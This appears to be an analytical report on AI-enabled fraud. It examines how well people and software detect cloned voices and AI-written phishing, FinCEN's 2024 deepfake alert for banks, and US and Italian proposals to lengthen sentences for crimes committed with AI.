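Without software, a finding of AI use may depend on a person who heard the voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran two experiments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In one, people heard two voices saying different things and judged whether they belonged to the same person, without being told that some voices might be AI-made. In the other, people heard single clips, half of them AI-made, and judged whether each was real. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), which summarises the results, listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure is more relevant to fraud, because an employee who takes a call is usually judging whether the caller is their boss, not whether the voice is AI-made.

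People did much better in an experiment reported in *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 participants each judged 30 short videos in person. The 31 with normal hearing were right 88% of the time and identified 90% of the videos in which only the voice was fake. They also judged 11% of the genuine videos to be fake.

The participants in this experiment were looking for fakes, and they could compare the voice with the speaker's lips, which is impossible on a phone call. Different cloning tools may also account for some of the gap.

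The same study included 49 people who were deaf or hard of hearing, some of whom used cochlear implants. As a group, they mistook 30% of the genuine videos for fakes. Hard-of-hearing participants caught fake voices as often as hearing participants did, but deaf participants without implants caught only 41% of them. Those deaf participants called genuine videos fake at about the same rate. A fraudster who knows that a target cannot hear clearly has less reason to clone a voice well.

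Warning people about deepfakes would not necessarily help either. Pasternak and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings made viewers more likely to call genuine clips fake without making them better at spotting deepfakes. An investigator should therefore give less weight to a victim's statement that "I'm sure it was AI" if the victim has just read about voice cloning.

### AI-written messages

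Hao and colleagues could measure their detectors' mistakes on a large collection of emails sent before ChatGPT, but somebody judging a single email cannot do that. An honest sender may write carefully and use few commas, and a fraudster can retype a chatbot's draft and add a few mistakes.

Email security companies mostly try to detect phishing, whether a person or AI wrote it. Chen and colleagues ran ten phishing detectors on human-written and AI-written messages, and nine did worse on the AI-written ones. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of messages came from different sources, which may explain part of the drop.

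A more controlled test gave different AI models the same prompts. The detector that had done best overall caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while a much weaker detector overall caught 88%. When the team compared ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, the method also affected which ones the detectors caught. The messages that got through tended to contain fewer obvious requests to log in or submit information.

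Chen and colleagues also scored messages for combinations of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority with a claim that time is short. In human-written email, all 21 combinations were stronger in phishing than in honest messages. In AI-written email, only two were, mainly because AI had made the honest messages more persuasive too. Honest companies that write with AI therefore make phishing harder to recognise.

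*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. The researchers trained a filter on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and honest emails from the energy company Enron, then tested it on phishing from 2015 to 2024. It was right 94% of the time, and they describe it as resilient against emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. However, 83% of the test emails were honest, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 83%. All the honest emails came from Enron around the turn of the century, so the filter may partly have learned to recognise one company's old mail.

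### Detecting AI and detecting fraud

A detector that never made a mistake about AI would still make mistakes about fraud. The two questions divide the same messages differently:

| | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| AI used | A supplier translates a real payment request with a chatbot | A caller clones an executive's voice |
| AI not used | A colleague telephones about an invoice | A mimic telephones, or a fraudster replays a genuine recording in a false setting |

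An AI detector checks whether material is AI-made, but a bank or an employee needs to know whether it is fraudulent. As more honest people use AI, a larger share of correct AI flags will fall on them. Some wrong flags will also fall on honest people. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, heavy skin smoothing, a common filter in video apps, raised the share of genuine images that a detector wrongly flagged from 27% to 39%.

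According to Ho and colleagues, developers usually go from claiming that a detector does well on a benchmark to claiming that it prevents fraud, which requires two separate pieces of evidence. They need to show that the results carry over to the generators, compression and channels that people meet in practice. Even then, they would still need to show that a correct detection stops the harm, which it does only if the warning arrives in time, the recipient can check the caller's identity, and the recipient takes notice.

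In two reported cases, protection came from checks that did not depend on the sound or picture. Someone impersonating a Ferrari executive failed because the target asked a question that only the real executive could have answered. In a 2026 case in Japan, a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person, before anybody had analysed the video. Both checks would have worked equally well against a human impostor.

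Ho and colleagues therefore propose testing a defence on whole conversations. Testers would measure how many attacks the defence stops before the victim acts, how many honest conversations it leaves alone, and how long before the decision it intervenes. If an employee sends the money in minute 12 and the warning appears in minute 15, the defence gets no credit, even if the warning was correct. Testers should include a comparison group with no defence, since some targets would have refused anyway. They should also report how common attacks are, because most warnings will be false alarms when fraud is rare.

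One proposal is to look for evidence of deception in whether the speaker has the authority claimed, whether the request follows normal procedure, and whether pressure increases when the listener tries to check. A caller who poses as the chief executive, asks to skip the approval form, forbids a call to the finance chief and says the deal will collapse today shows all three signs, however the voice was made.

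Ho and colleagues have not tested whether different people would label these signs the same way, or whether the signs would prevent more fraud than a media detector alone. Real emergencies also produce urgent and unusual requests, and habits of speech differ between cultures and workplaces. Software that analyses the flow of a conversation needs access to what people say, which raises privacy problems. Calling the supposed speaker back on a known number avoids these problems because it requires no recording, and nobody has to judge whether the first voice was synthetic.

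## Warning signs for banks: the US Treasury's 2024 deepfake alert

On November 13, 2024, FinCEN issued an alert (FIN-2024-Alert004) encouraging US financial institutions that doubt a customer's identity to examine the customer's photograph for traces of AI and to check the person behind it. FinCEN reported that suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, often involving identity documents that criminals had altered or invented. The alert listed nine red flag indicators, which are signs that institutions should treat as grounds for closer scrutiny. FinCEN also asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report connected with the alert.

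A bank can do all of this without proving that anyone used AI, because a report needs only suspicion. The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, and FinCEN reminded banks of it but did not extend it. If a bank is sure that a driver's licence is false but can't tell whether the forger used an image generator or ordinary editing software, it has the same duty to report, and its doubt about AI affects only whether it adds the key term.

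### The nine indicators

The table sorts the indicators by whether using them requires someone to judge that AI made something. The sorting and the examples in the last column do not come from FinCEN.

| Red flag indicator | Does it depend on AI? | An honest customer who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The identity photo matches a picture in an online gallery of AI-made faces | Yes | Almost nobody |
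| Deepfake detection software flags the customer's photo or video | Yes | Someone who used a beauty filter |
| AI-text detection software flags the customer's profile or answers | Yes | Someone who wrote or translated them with a chatbot |
| The photo shows signs of alteration, or doesn't fit details such as the date of birth | Borderline | Someone with an old or retouched photo |
| The customer uses a webcam plugin in a live check, or asks to switch channels after repeated glitches | Borderline | Someone with a virtual background or a bad connection |
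| Identity documents contradict each other | No | Someone who changed their name on marriage |
| The customer refuses multifactor authentication, such as a code sent by text as well as a password | No | Someone without a mobile phone |
| Location or device data don't fit the identity documents | No | A traveller or recent immigrant |
| A new or little-used account has rapid transactions, large payments to risky recipients or many rejected payments | No | The owner of a new business |

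American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* similarly described the device and new-account indicators as signs of fraud in general.

The gallery match is probably the most reliable of the three signs that depend on AI. Some websites publish large collections of computer-generated faces, and if a fraudster puts one on a false licence, an image search can find it. Nobody has to interpret a detector's score, because the gallery's owner has already labelled the pictures as AI-made. A match is also direct evidence of fraud, since no real customer has that face. But a match with a stock photograph or a stranger's social media page would be equally strong evidence, so the sign is strong mainly because the picture is a copy. The sign fails if the fraudster generates a new face instead of downloading one.

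Two indicators are borderline. An employee who notices signs of alteration in a photo has to judge that somebody changed it, but not that they used AI. The same indicator includes a face that looks far too young for the stated date of birth, which would also expose a fraudster using a stolen photo of a real person. The webcam indicator concerns live checks, in which a customer confirms their identity by video or audio. A fraudster can use a plugin to show the bank a video made earlier, or may invent technical faults to escape the check. FinCEN had deepfakes in mind, but a plugin can also play an ordinary recording.

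Nearly all the indicators concern customers who are not who they claim to be. FinCEN also described scams in which a genuine customer is tricked into sending money by a cloned voice or a fake executive, and the alert's footnotes cite the Arup case. But none of the nine indicators mentions a voice, and only the last would help much in a case like Arup's. A real employee made the payments for a real company, so the company's bank had no false document to find. The five accounts that received the money might have attracted attention if they were new and the money left quickly.

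### How banks found the fakes

Detection software plays a fairly small part in FinCEN's account of how banks discovered AI-made documents. Banks often found them by rechecking the documents a customer had submitted to open an account, after missing the fake the first time. An image search might then trace the photo to a gallery of AI-generated faces. Banks and their identity-verification firms could also examine a file's metadata or run detection software.

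Banks found other fakes by investigating accounts that already looked suspicious. FinCEN gave six examples of what might prompt a closer look:

- someone logs in from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer
- several similar accounts seem to act together
- large payments go to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges
- many payments are rejected or reversed
- a new account makes a burst of transactions
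- money leaves as soon as it arrives, by a route that is hard to reverse

A bank can observe all six signs without deciding whether AI was used. In these cases, the account's behaviour led the bank to the document before anyone asked how the forger had made it.

This is good evidence that ordinary monitoring can expose AI-made documents, but not that it exposes most of them. A fraudster who keeps an account quiet for a year gives the bank no reason to look again, and FinCEN gave no figures for how many fakes banks found by each method. Banks also have reason to use AI-specific signs when an account opens, because they have no transactions to study yet. An applicant who submitted a licence with an invented face and consistent details, and logged in from the right city, would show none of the four signs in the table that work whatever tool the fraudster used. A deepfake detector might stop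 the fraud before any money moved.

### Few fakes among many applications

If a bank runs a detector on every application, most of the applications it flags can be genuine, because most applicants are honest. FinCEN published no error rates or base rate, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 applications and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, contain a fake photo. A detector that catches 80% of fakes flags 4,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 995,000 genuine applications, that adds 49,750 false alarms. Only about 7% of the 53,750 flagged applications then contain a fake photo.

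Now suppose that the bank also looks for a behavioural sign, such as location data that don't fit the documents. The sign appears in 70% of fake applications and 2% of genuine ones, and for the moment it is independent of the detector. This means that, among the fakes, the sign is equally common whether or not the detector flagged them, and that the same holds among genuine applications. The bank can combine the two in different ways:

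| The bank acts on | Fakes flagged | Genuine applications flagged | Share of flags that are fake | Share of fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% | 20% |
| The behavioural sign alone | 3,500 | 19,900 | 15% | 30% |
| Both together | 2,800 | 995 | 74% | 44% |
| Either one | 4,700 | 68,655 | 6% | 6% |

If the bank requires both signs, it flags 3,795 applications, 74% of them fake, but misses 2,200 fakes, or 44% of the total. The best rule depends on what the bank does next. It may be able to run a quick image search on 53,750 photos, but refusing 53,750 people an account to stop 4,000 fakes would be hard to defend.

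A bank could look for the behavioural sign first and run the detector only on the 23,400 applications that show it, which is close to what FinCEN described banks doing in practice. It would end with the same 3,795 cases whichever check came first, but this order would mean examining far fewer honest people's faces.

Making the detector stricter is a worse way to cut false alarms than the two-sign rule. BitMind's image detector caught 58% of circulating fakes at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images. At those rates, the bank would get 12,850 flags, 23% of them correct. It would miss 42% of the fakes, almost as many as under the two-sign rule, and get more than nine times as many false alarms.

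### When the signs are not independent

The 74% figure relies heavily on the two signs being independent, which is doubtful for real customers. A recent immigrant might apply with a foreign SIM card and a cheap phone whose camera smooths faces heavily. The smoothing could confuse the detector, and the SIM card could produce the wrong location. Suppose the behavioural sign appears in 10% of the genuine applications that the detector wrongly flags, but still in only 2% of genuine applications overall. The number of honest people who show both signs then rises from 995 to 4,975, and the share of applications with both signs that are fake falls from 74% to 36%. If the behavioural sign appears in 20% of the wrongly flagged applications, the share falls to 22%.

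Among the fakes, a link between the two signs could raise or lower the number caught. Careless forgers may also be careless about their location. If the location sign appeared in 85% of the fakes that the detector caught, requiring both signs would catch 3,400 fakes and miss 32%. But if the best forgers were the least careful about their location, requiring both could miss as many as half.

Some of FinCEN's indicators are almost certain to overlap. For example, a beauty filter could make a photo look altered to an employee and also set off a deepfake detector, so a bank that adds up red flags would count the same filter twice. Two detectors trained on similar pictures would cause the same problem, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A device's location and a photo's features have less in common, so together they are usually better evidence, even if they are not fully independent.

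To find out how much the signs overlap, a bank would have to investigate some applications that neither sign had flagged. Few banks have an obvious reason to spend money on this. Signs such as rapid transactions appear only after the account is open, so they can support a suspicious activity report but may come too late to protect the person whose money passed through the account.

### Honest customers who use AI

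AI-written text would be a weak indicator of fraud even if software could identify it without error. If 30% of honest applicants and 60% of fraudsters used a chatbot to help with their answers, the software would flag 298,500 honest people and 3,000 fraudsters among the same million applications. Only about 1% of the people flagged would be fraudsters, compared with 0.5% of all applicants.

Honest customers may use a chatbot to describe their business in good English, but they have little reason to submit an AI-made identity photo. Selfies fall in between, since phones and apps often retouch them automatically. A bank could therefore reasonably drop the text indicator and keep the photo ones, or use text only to compare accounts. For example, twenty applicants who give the same unusual answer word for word deserve attention whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

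FinCEN cautions banks against relying on any single indicator, which gives honest customers some protection, but how much depends on what the bank's staff do after a customer is flagged. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so someone who set off a text detector may never be able to explain that they used a translation tool. Without mentioning a report, the bank can still ask the customer to visit a branch or provide another document, which an honest person can usually do.

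Weak indicators also create work for the government. Andrea Gacki (2026), FinCEN's director, told a House subcommittee in July that the bureau did not want institutions spending time and money on reports of little or no value to law enforcement (*Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*). A report based only on a chatbot-like answer would probably fall into that category.

### What the key term can count

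The key term mainly helps investigators find reports. Banks and other financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and 464 government agencies could search them. An investigator who searched for the deepfake term might discover that several banks had received licences with the same invented face, though each bank would have seen only the licence it received.

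The term shares some weaknesses with the FBI's label as a measure of AI use. FinCEN asked banks to add it to show a connection between the activity and the alert, which is a looser test than whether AI was used. A bank could add it because a customer refused a live check and moved money quickly, even if the forger used no AI. Another bank could discover a false passport and leave the term out because it never considered AI. However, bank staff have usually seen the documents, so their suspicions should be better informed than those of a victim who remembers only a voice on the phone.

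The number of reports doesn't equal the number of frauds either, because several banks may report the same scheme and one report may cover many transactions. FinCEN also asked for any other key terms that described the underlying fraud, so a report on a romance scam with a deepfake could appear in the totals for both deepfakes and romance scams. Adding those totals would count it twice.

Dollar totals from bank reports need similar care because they measure financial activity, not losses. The same money can pass through several accounts and appear in more than one bank's report, and banks also report payments that they stopped. In September 2026, FinCEN (2026) published an analysis of 33,904 reports on suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, which involved about $12.7 billion in financial activity. Greig (2026), however, described the sum as money stolen from Americans in *Treasury urges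 banks to file cyber scam reports*.

### Results and revisions since 2024

In the two years since the alert, FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of reports with the deepfake term or any other result. The *Year in Review* includes the alert in a list of publications but gives no results from it. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses*, a list of its studies of bank reports, had entries on ransomware, fentanyl and stolen cheques but none on deepfakes.

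The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* has a special section on AI in fraud. The section takes its figures from the FBI, which received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025. From bank reports, it only repeats the 2024 finding that criminals had opened accounts with suspected AI-made identities. The assessment's section on the financial exploitation of older people, by contrast, counts more than 155,000 bank reports in the year after FinCEN issued an advisory on the subject.

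This may be only a matter of time. The count for older people came out nearly two years after the advisory, and the cryptocurrency analysis three years after FinCEN's first alert on those scams. But FinCEN issued an alert on student aid fraud in July 2026, and by October the Treasury had used bank reports to identify about $270 million in federal aid linked to suspicious activity (Appel, 2026, *Bank reports help FinCEN identify $270M in possible student aid schemes*).

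Reports prompted by the student aid alert are also easier to count, because FinCEN (2026) asked banks to include a key term and told them which box to tick for the type of fraud. The indicators that the law firm Orrick (2026) picked out concern money and accounts, such as a new account whose only income is student aid refunds, or a refund to someone with no record of enrolment. Fraudsters may well use chatbots to pose as students, but a bank can recognise these signs without knowing whether they did.

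Even a published count would be hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Reports of suspected human smuggling fell by 62% in 2025, to 11,018, according to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026). FinCEN could compare this with a large fall in illegal border crossings over the same period, which makes it more likely that smuggling itself had declined. No comparable outside figure exists for AI-made identity documents. If deepfake reports doubled, the cause might be more deepfakes, better detectors or banks reminding staff to use the term. Consistent terminology would not solve this problem, although Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) have called for it across government and business so that the scale of fraud is easier to measure.

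FinCEN's publications show no revision of the nine indicators either. Its list of key terms, updated in July 2026, marks several terms as rescinded but still includes the deepfake term, with no later alert attached. *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), a FinCEN notice on relationship scams, still refers banks to the 2024 alert for filing instructions. The text indicator therefore remains one of the nine, even though far more people now write with AI than in 2024.

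FinCEN already has the material to decide which indicators to keep. Its analysts could read a random sample of the reports that include the deepfake term and record what first made each bank suspicious. They could count how often an AI detector started the inquiry and how often it only supported a suspicion that began with the account. Outsiders can't do this because the reports are confidential.

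## Longer sentences for using AI: two US proposals and Italy's 2025 law

A court needs proof that a defendant used AI before it can punish them for it, whereas a bank can report a customer on suspicion alone. Several governments have considered aggravated penalties for using AI, meaning a heavier maximum or recommended sentence that applies when AI use is proved. In the United States, a bill in Congress would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI, and the Justice Department has asked for a similar change to the guidelines that judges consult when choosing a sentence below the maximum. Italy passed a law creating such penalties in 2025.

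These rules have one advantage over others that depend on proving AI use: if the prosecution cannot prove it, the offender is still guilty of fraud and receives the ordinary sentence. Trying to prove AI use does take some court time.

### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (H.R. 6306) in the House of Representatives on November 25, 2025. In a news report on Lieu's official website, Dunn says the bill "strengthens penalties" for fraud committed with AI. A summary on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup says it raises some prison terms.

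It doesn't raise any. The table compares the bill with the current maximums in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, which contains most federal criminal law.

| Offence | Present maximum | Maximum under the bill if AI assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud and wire fraud | 20 years; general limit on fines | 20 years; $1 million |
| Mail or wire fraud that affects a bank or disaster relief | 30 years; $1 million | 30 years; $2 million, with or without AI |
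| Bank fraud | 30 years; $1 million | 30 years; $2 million |
| Money laundering | 20 years; $500,000 or twice the sum laundered | 20 years; $1 million or three times the sum laundered |
| Money laundering in an undercover operation | 20 years; general limit on fines | 20 years; general limit on fines |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years; general limit on fines | 3 years; $1 million |

Wire fraud, meaning fraud by telephone, internet or other electronic communication, covers most of the cases in this report. The bill would leave the maximum sentence for wire fraud at 20 years.

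The higher fines would also make less difference than they seem to. The general limit for a serious offence is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, according to guidance on tax crimes from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). But the U.S. Code also lets a court impose a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or the victims' loss, whichever is greater. If a fraudster steals $300,000, the maximum fine is already $600,000, and the bill would raise it to $1 million. If the theft is $500,000, the maximum is already $1 million and the AI clause adds nothing. For a loss the size of Arup's, the present maximum would be more than $51 million.

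The AI clause for wire fraud therefore matters only for frauds under $500,000, and then only if the offender has money left after repaying the victims. It would make more difference where the victim loses no money. The bill's findings describe callers who used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The Rubio calls were apparently meant to obtain information and access to accounts, so a court might have no loss to double. The money laundering clause would raise the maximum fine whatever the amount laundered. Someone who laundered $10 million, for example, could face $30 million instead of $20 million.

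Some of the bill's drafting is odd. The clause on undercover operations, in which the police supply the supposed criminal proceeds, repeats the existing penalty. The bill also doubles the maximum fine for mail or wire fraud that affects a bank, whether or not AI was involved, although its stated purpose is to increase penalties for crimes using AI.

The amendment might even lower one maximum sentence. An AI-assisted wire fraud that affects a bank falls under two provisions of the amended section, one allowing 30 years in prison and a later one allowing 20. A defence lawyer could argue that the later, more specific provision applies. A court would probably reject this, because Congress is unlikely to have meant to lower the maximum for using AI, but clearer drafting would prevent the argument.

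The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup still listed it there in June 2026. An earlier version, which AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* dates to November 2024, lapsed with the previous Congress. This one will lapse too if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### What the bill counts as AI

The bill applies to offences committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". It does not define assistance, and its definition of AI comes from a 2020 law on research policy. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system must also take in information about an environment, build a model from it by automated analysis,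 and use the model to produce options for information or action.

An old-fashioned spelling checker compares each word with a list and suggests the nearest match. It makes recommendations for an objective that a person set, so it meets the first part of the definition. It probably fails the second, because a programmer supplied the list and the software never builds a model from its input. A modern grammar checker or a phone's predictive keyboard, by contrast, suggests words using a model that its developers trained on large amounts of text.

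Translation software is an even clearer case, since most of it now runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot. A fraudster who invents the whole deception himself and uses software only to translate it would almost certainly count as using AI. A defence lawyer could argue that a translated sentence does not influence an "environment", but a court that accepted this would have trouble explaining why a chatbot's email does.

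Software can also assist a fraud without producing any of its words or pictures. When a fraudster buys advertisements on a social network, a model chooses who sees them. A strict reading of "assistance" would include that model, which the fraudster may not know about. The bill does not say whether the offender must know that AI was involved.

Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring such cases. Still, proving that a fraudster's phone had a predictive keyboard is easy and doesn't show how serious the fraud was. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* reports that civil liberties groups have asked whether the definition is narrow enough and how prosecutors would prove AI involvement. These concerns conflict, because limiting the clause to cloned voices and faces would cover fewer trivial cases but require prosecutors to prove the facts that are hardest to establish.

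Prosecutors would also have to prove the use of AI to a jury. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the maximum penalty. It extended the rule to criminal fines in 2012. A prosecutor who wanted the $1 million fine would therefore have to prove AI use to that standard. For a fine of twice the loss, the prosecutor would have to prove only the loss, which usually appears in bank records already needed for the fraud charge.

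### The Justice Department's request

Few fraudsters receive anything near 20 years, so the maximum matters less than the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines give each offence a number of levels and add more for circumstances such as a larger loss. A table converts the total into a recommended range. For someone with no criminal record, level 16 means 21 to 27 months in prison and level 18 means 27 to 33. Judges must consider the range but may depart from it.

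In February 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that prosecutors would seek longer sentences for offences that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. That July, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the Sentencing Commission, the independent agency that writes the sentencing guidelines, to consider a sentence increase for any defendant who used AI to commit an offence, prepare for it or avoid arrest.

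The request was much broader than the announcement because it did not require AI to have made the offence more dangerous. For example, a bank robber who asked a chatbot when the branch closed would have used AI to prepare for the crime. The department did not say how many levels the increase should add or how the guidelines should define AI.

The department did explain why the existing increases were not enough. The fraud guideline already adds two levels for "sophisticated means", and another guideline covers defendants who used a special skill. It wanted an increase that would apply to every type of crime and would not require the AI use to be sophisticated or skilled. This is the strongest part of its case, since AI lets people with no skill do things that once required it. Someone who clones a voice with a cheap app has done nothing sophisticated, but the victim hears the same voice an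 expert would have produced.

The sophisticated means increase still covers many of the worst frauds. The lawyer Jennie VonCannon, in *How harsher penalties for AI crimes may work in practice*, points out that prosecutors could already ask for it in AI cases. If the people behind the Arup call had been sentenced in the US, the judge could have relied on the staged meeting, the several impersonated colleagues and the five receiving accounts, none of which depends on how the fraudsters made the pictures.

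Judges use the increase fairly often. According to Citizen Portal, an online summary of public meetings, a presentation to the Commission reported that courts applied it to 977 people in fiscal year 2024, or 20% of those sentenced under the fraud guideline. About 16% of the 977 qualified because a substantial part of the scheme took place outside the United States. Foreign activity is common in online fraud and often easier to prove than AI use.

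### The Commission's draft

In December 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) published a draft that would have revised the rules on sophisticated conduct. One option would have replaced the separate provisions in various guidelines with a single adjustment for all offences. The other would have left those provisions in place and given judges a uniform explanation of what they meant. Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission's Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* described the draft as narrowing the definition of sophisticated conduct.

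The draft's disputed wording suggested that a judge could find sophistication where the offender had used "advanced or emerging technologies" in a way that was not routine. It did not mention AI. Unlike the Justice Department's request, it would have excluded a fraudster who only used a chatbot to correct an email. It would also have covered less AI use each year, as cloned voices and face swaps became routine.

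The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported part of the draft but opposed the technology wording, which it took to be aimed at AI. It accepted longer sentences for conduct that increased the scale of an offence or made the offender especially hard to detect, because it considered such frauds different in kind for victims and society. By this reasoning, using AI should not itself lengthen a sentence. If a fraudster uses AI to contact 100,000 people instead of 100, the scale already justifies the increase, and there is no reason for one when AI changes neither the scale nor the chance of detection.

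The foundation is right that the technology wording would add little to the scale and detection tests. The wording could save a judge some work, because it may be easier to see that a fraudster used an unusual tool than to measure how much harder the tool made detection. With AI, though, it is often harder to prove that the fraudster used the tool than to measure its effect on detection.

On April 16, 2026, the Commission voted for seven amendments on other subjects, including drug offences, inflation and cases with multiple counts (Resch, 2026, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*). It left out several proposals, including the one on sophisticated means, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. Adopting an amendment takes four votes, one more than publishing a draft. The notice to Congress set November 1, 2026 as the amendments' effective date. The guidelines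 therefore still contain no general increase for using AI, and the rule on sophisticated means is unchanged.

The amendments that the Commission did adopt suggest another difficulty, which is that a provision for a particular technology can stay in the guidelines for years with almost no effect on sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) removed more than two dozen increases that courts rarely or never applied, including one for trespass cases in which the offender had also broken into a protected computer. That increase probably went unused because prosecutors charge computer intrusion under other laws, so an AI increase would not necessarily go unused too.

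### Italy's law

Italy's Law 132/2025, a general law on AI, took effect in October 2025. It added AI use to the criminal code's list of aggravating circumstances, which can apply to almost any crime. According to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the new circumstance applies when the AI system was an insidious means, when its use hindered public or private defence, or when it made the consequences of the crime worse.

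An Italian prosecutor therefore needs to prove both that the offender used AI and that the AI mattered in one of these ways, which is a stricter test than in either American proposal. Use of the predictive keyboard would not meet this test. A cloned voice would probably count as an insidious means because it hides who is speaking. It might also have hindered private defence if the victim would otherwise have recognised a stranger and hung up.

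Worse consequences could be the hardest ground to prove, because the court must compare the fraud with one that never happened. Suppose a pensioner sends €20,000 to a caller who sounds like her grandson. The court knows how much she lost, but it would have to decide whether she would have sent less to a person imitating his voice. This ground is easier to apply when AI let the offender reach many more victims, because a court can count them.

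The Italian law raises the penalty for market rigging with AI, but a typical impersonation fraud falls under the general aggravating circumstance. Ordinary fraud carries up to three years in prison, and this circumstance can add up to a third, for a maximum of four years. Judges can also offset it against mitigating circumstances, so proving AI use may not lengthen the sentence at all.

The same law created a separate offence that carries one to five years in prison, more than ordinary fraud. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified and that could mislead people into thinking they are genuine. Someone who publishes a fake video of a doctor recommending an investment could commit this offence against the doctor as well as fraud against the viewers.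 Prosecution usually requires a complaint from the victim.

AI use is part of the definition of this offence, so failing to prove it matters more here than it does for the aggravating circumstance. If the fake video turns out to have been made with a lookalike or ordinary editing software, the defendant is not guilty of the new offence, even though the harm to the doctor is the same. The fraud charge would remain.

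A criminal law cannot apply to acts committed before it took effect, and Italian trials are slow. Any early judgments will therefore probably come from cases that were simple to prove, such as those with a guilty plea, and will offer little guidance on contested ones.

### Proving AI use in court

In all of these systems, the offender usually has the best evidence of AI use. A seized laptop might contain voice-cloning software, a recording of the executive taken from YouTube and the finished audio file. If that file matches a voicemail the victim saved, prosecutors don't need an AI detector. A chatbot's history might contain drafts of the messages the victim received. Records from the AI company can sometimes provide the same proof if the police know which company to ask.

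Accomplices and defendants can also provide evidence that AI was used. An accomplice who cooperates with the police can describe how the group worked, as insiders did in interviews with Gressel and colleagues. More than nine in ten federal convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, in which the defendant may admit to using AI. Prosecutors could also offer to drop the AI allegation in return for a plea to the fraud itself. A rule could therefore affect negotiations even if it rarely changed the sentences judges imposed, though outsiders would find this hard to measure.

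Expert analysis of the recording is more useful for confirming other evidence than for replacing it, since even good detectors miss many fakes. In federal court, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would extend these requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. A prosecutor who wanted to give the jury a detector's score of 0.93 would then have to show that the software works on recordings like the one in the case, and the usual tests provide little support for that.

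The standard of proof also differs between the two US proposals. Under the bill, a jury would have to find AI use beyond reasonable doubt. Under the guidelines, a judge normally decides such facts at a sentencing hearing, on the balance of probabilities and without most of the rules that restrict evidence at trial. Suppose the police found a cloning app on the defendant's phone but no saved audio, and the victim had not recorded the call. A judge who thought it 70% likely that the voice was synthetic could apply a guideline increase, while a jury with the same doubts should refuse the higher fine. The Justice Department's proposal is therefore much easier for prosecutors, but it would also lengthen more sentences by mistake.

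Even an increase that needs only the lower standard can fail if one of its conditions is hard to meet, as the Justice Department's letter shows. In November 2023, the Commission added two levels for dealers who passed off fentanyl pills as real medicine while deliberately avoiding the truth about them. Courts applied the increase to one defendant in its first two months. The department blamed the requirement that the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" the pills as genuine, since dealers speak in code or rely on the pills' appearance. Two months is too short to judge a sentencing rule, and other explanations are possible. Still, the department recognised the problem in drug cases and, a few pages later in the same letter, proposed an AI increase without discussing how prosecutors would prove AI use.

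Police can get nearly all the good evidence of AI use only after they have identified and searched a suspect. By then they can often prove the fraud without that evidence, as prosecutors in the New York case may be able to do. Longer sentences for using AI therefore make no difference in unsolved cases, and in solved ones they mostly affect offenders who kept their files.

### Deterrence

The Justice Department argued that a sentencing increase would send an "early signal" to people thinking of using AI for crime. It also said that AI can help offenders delay or avoid detection, which is a reason for longer sentences under the standard economic account of crime. In that account, the expected punishment deters offenders, and it equals the sentence multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If AI halves the chance of being caught, the sentence must double to keep the expected punishment the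 same.

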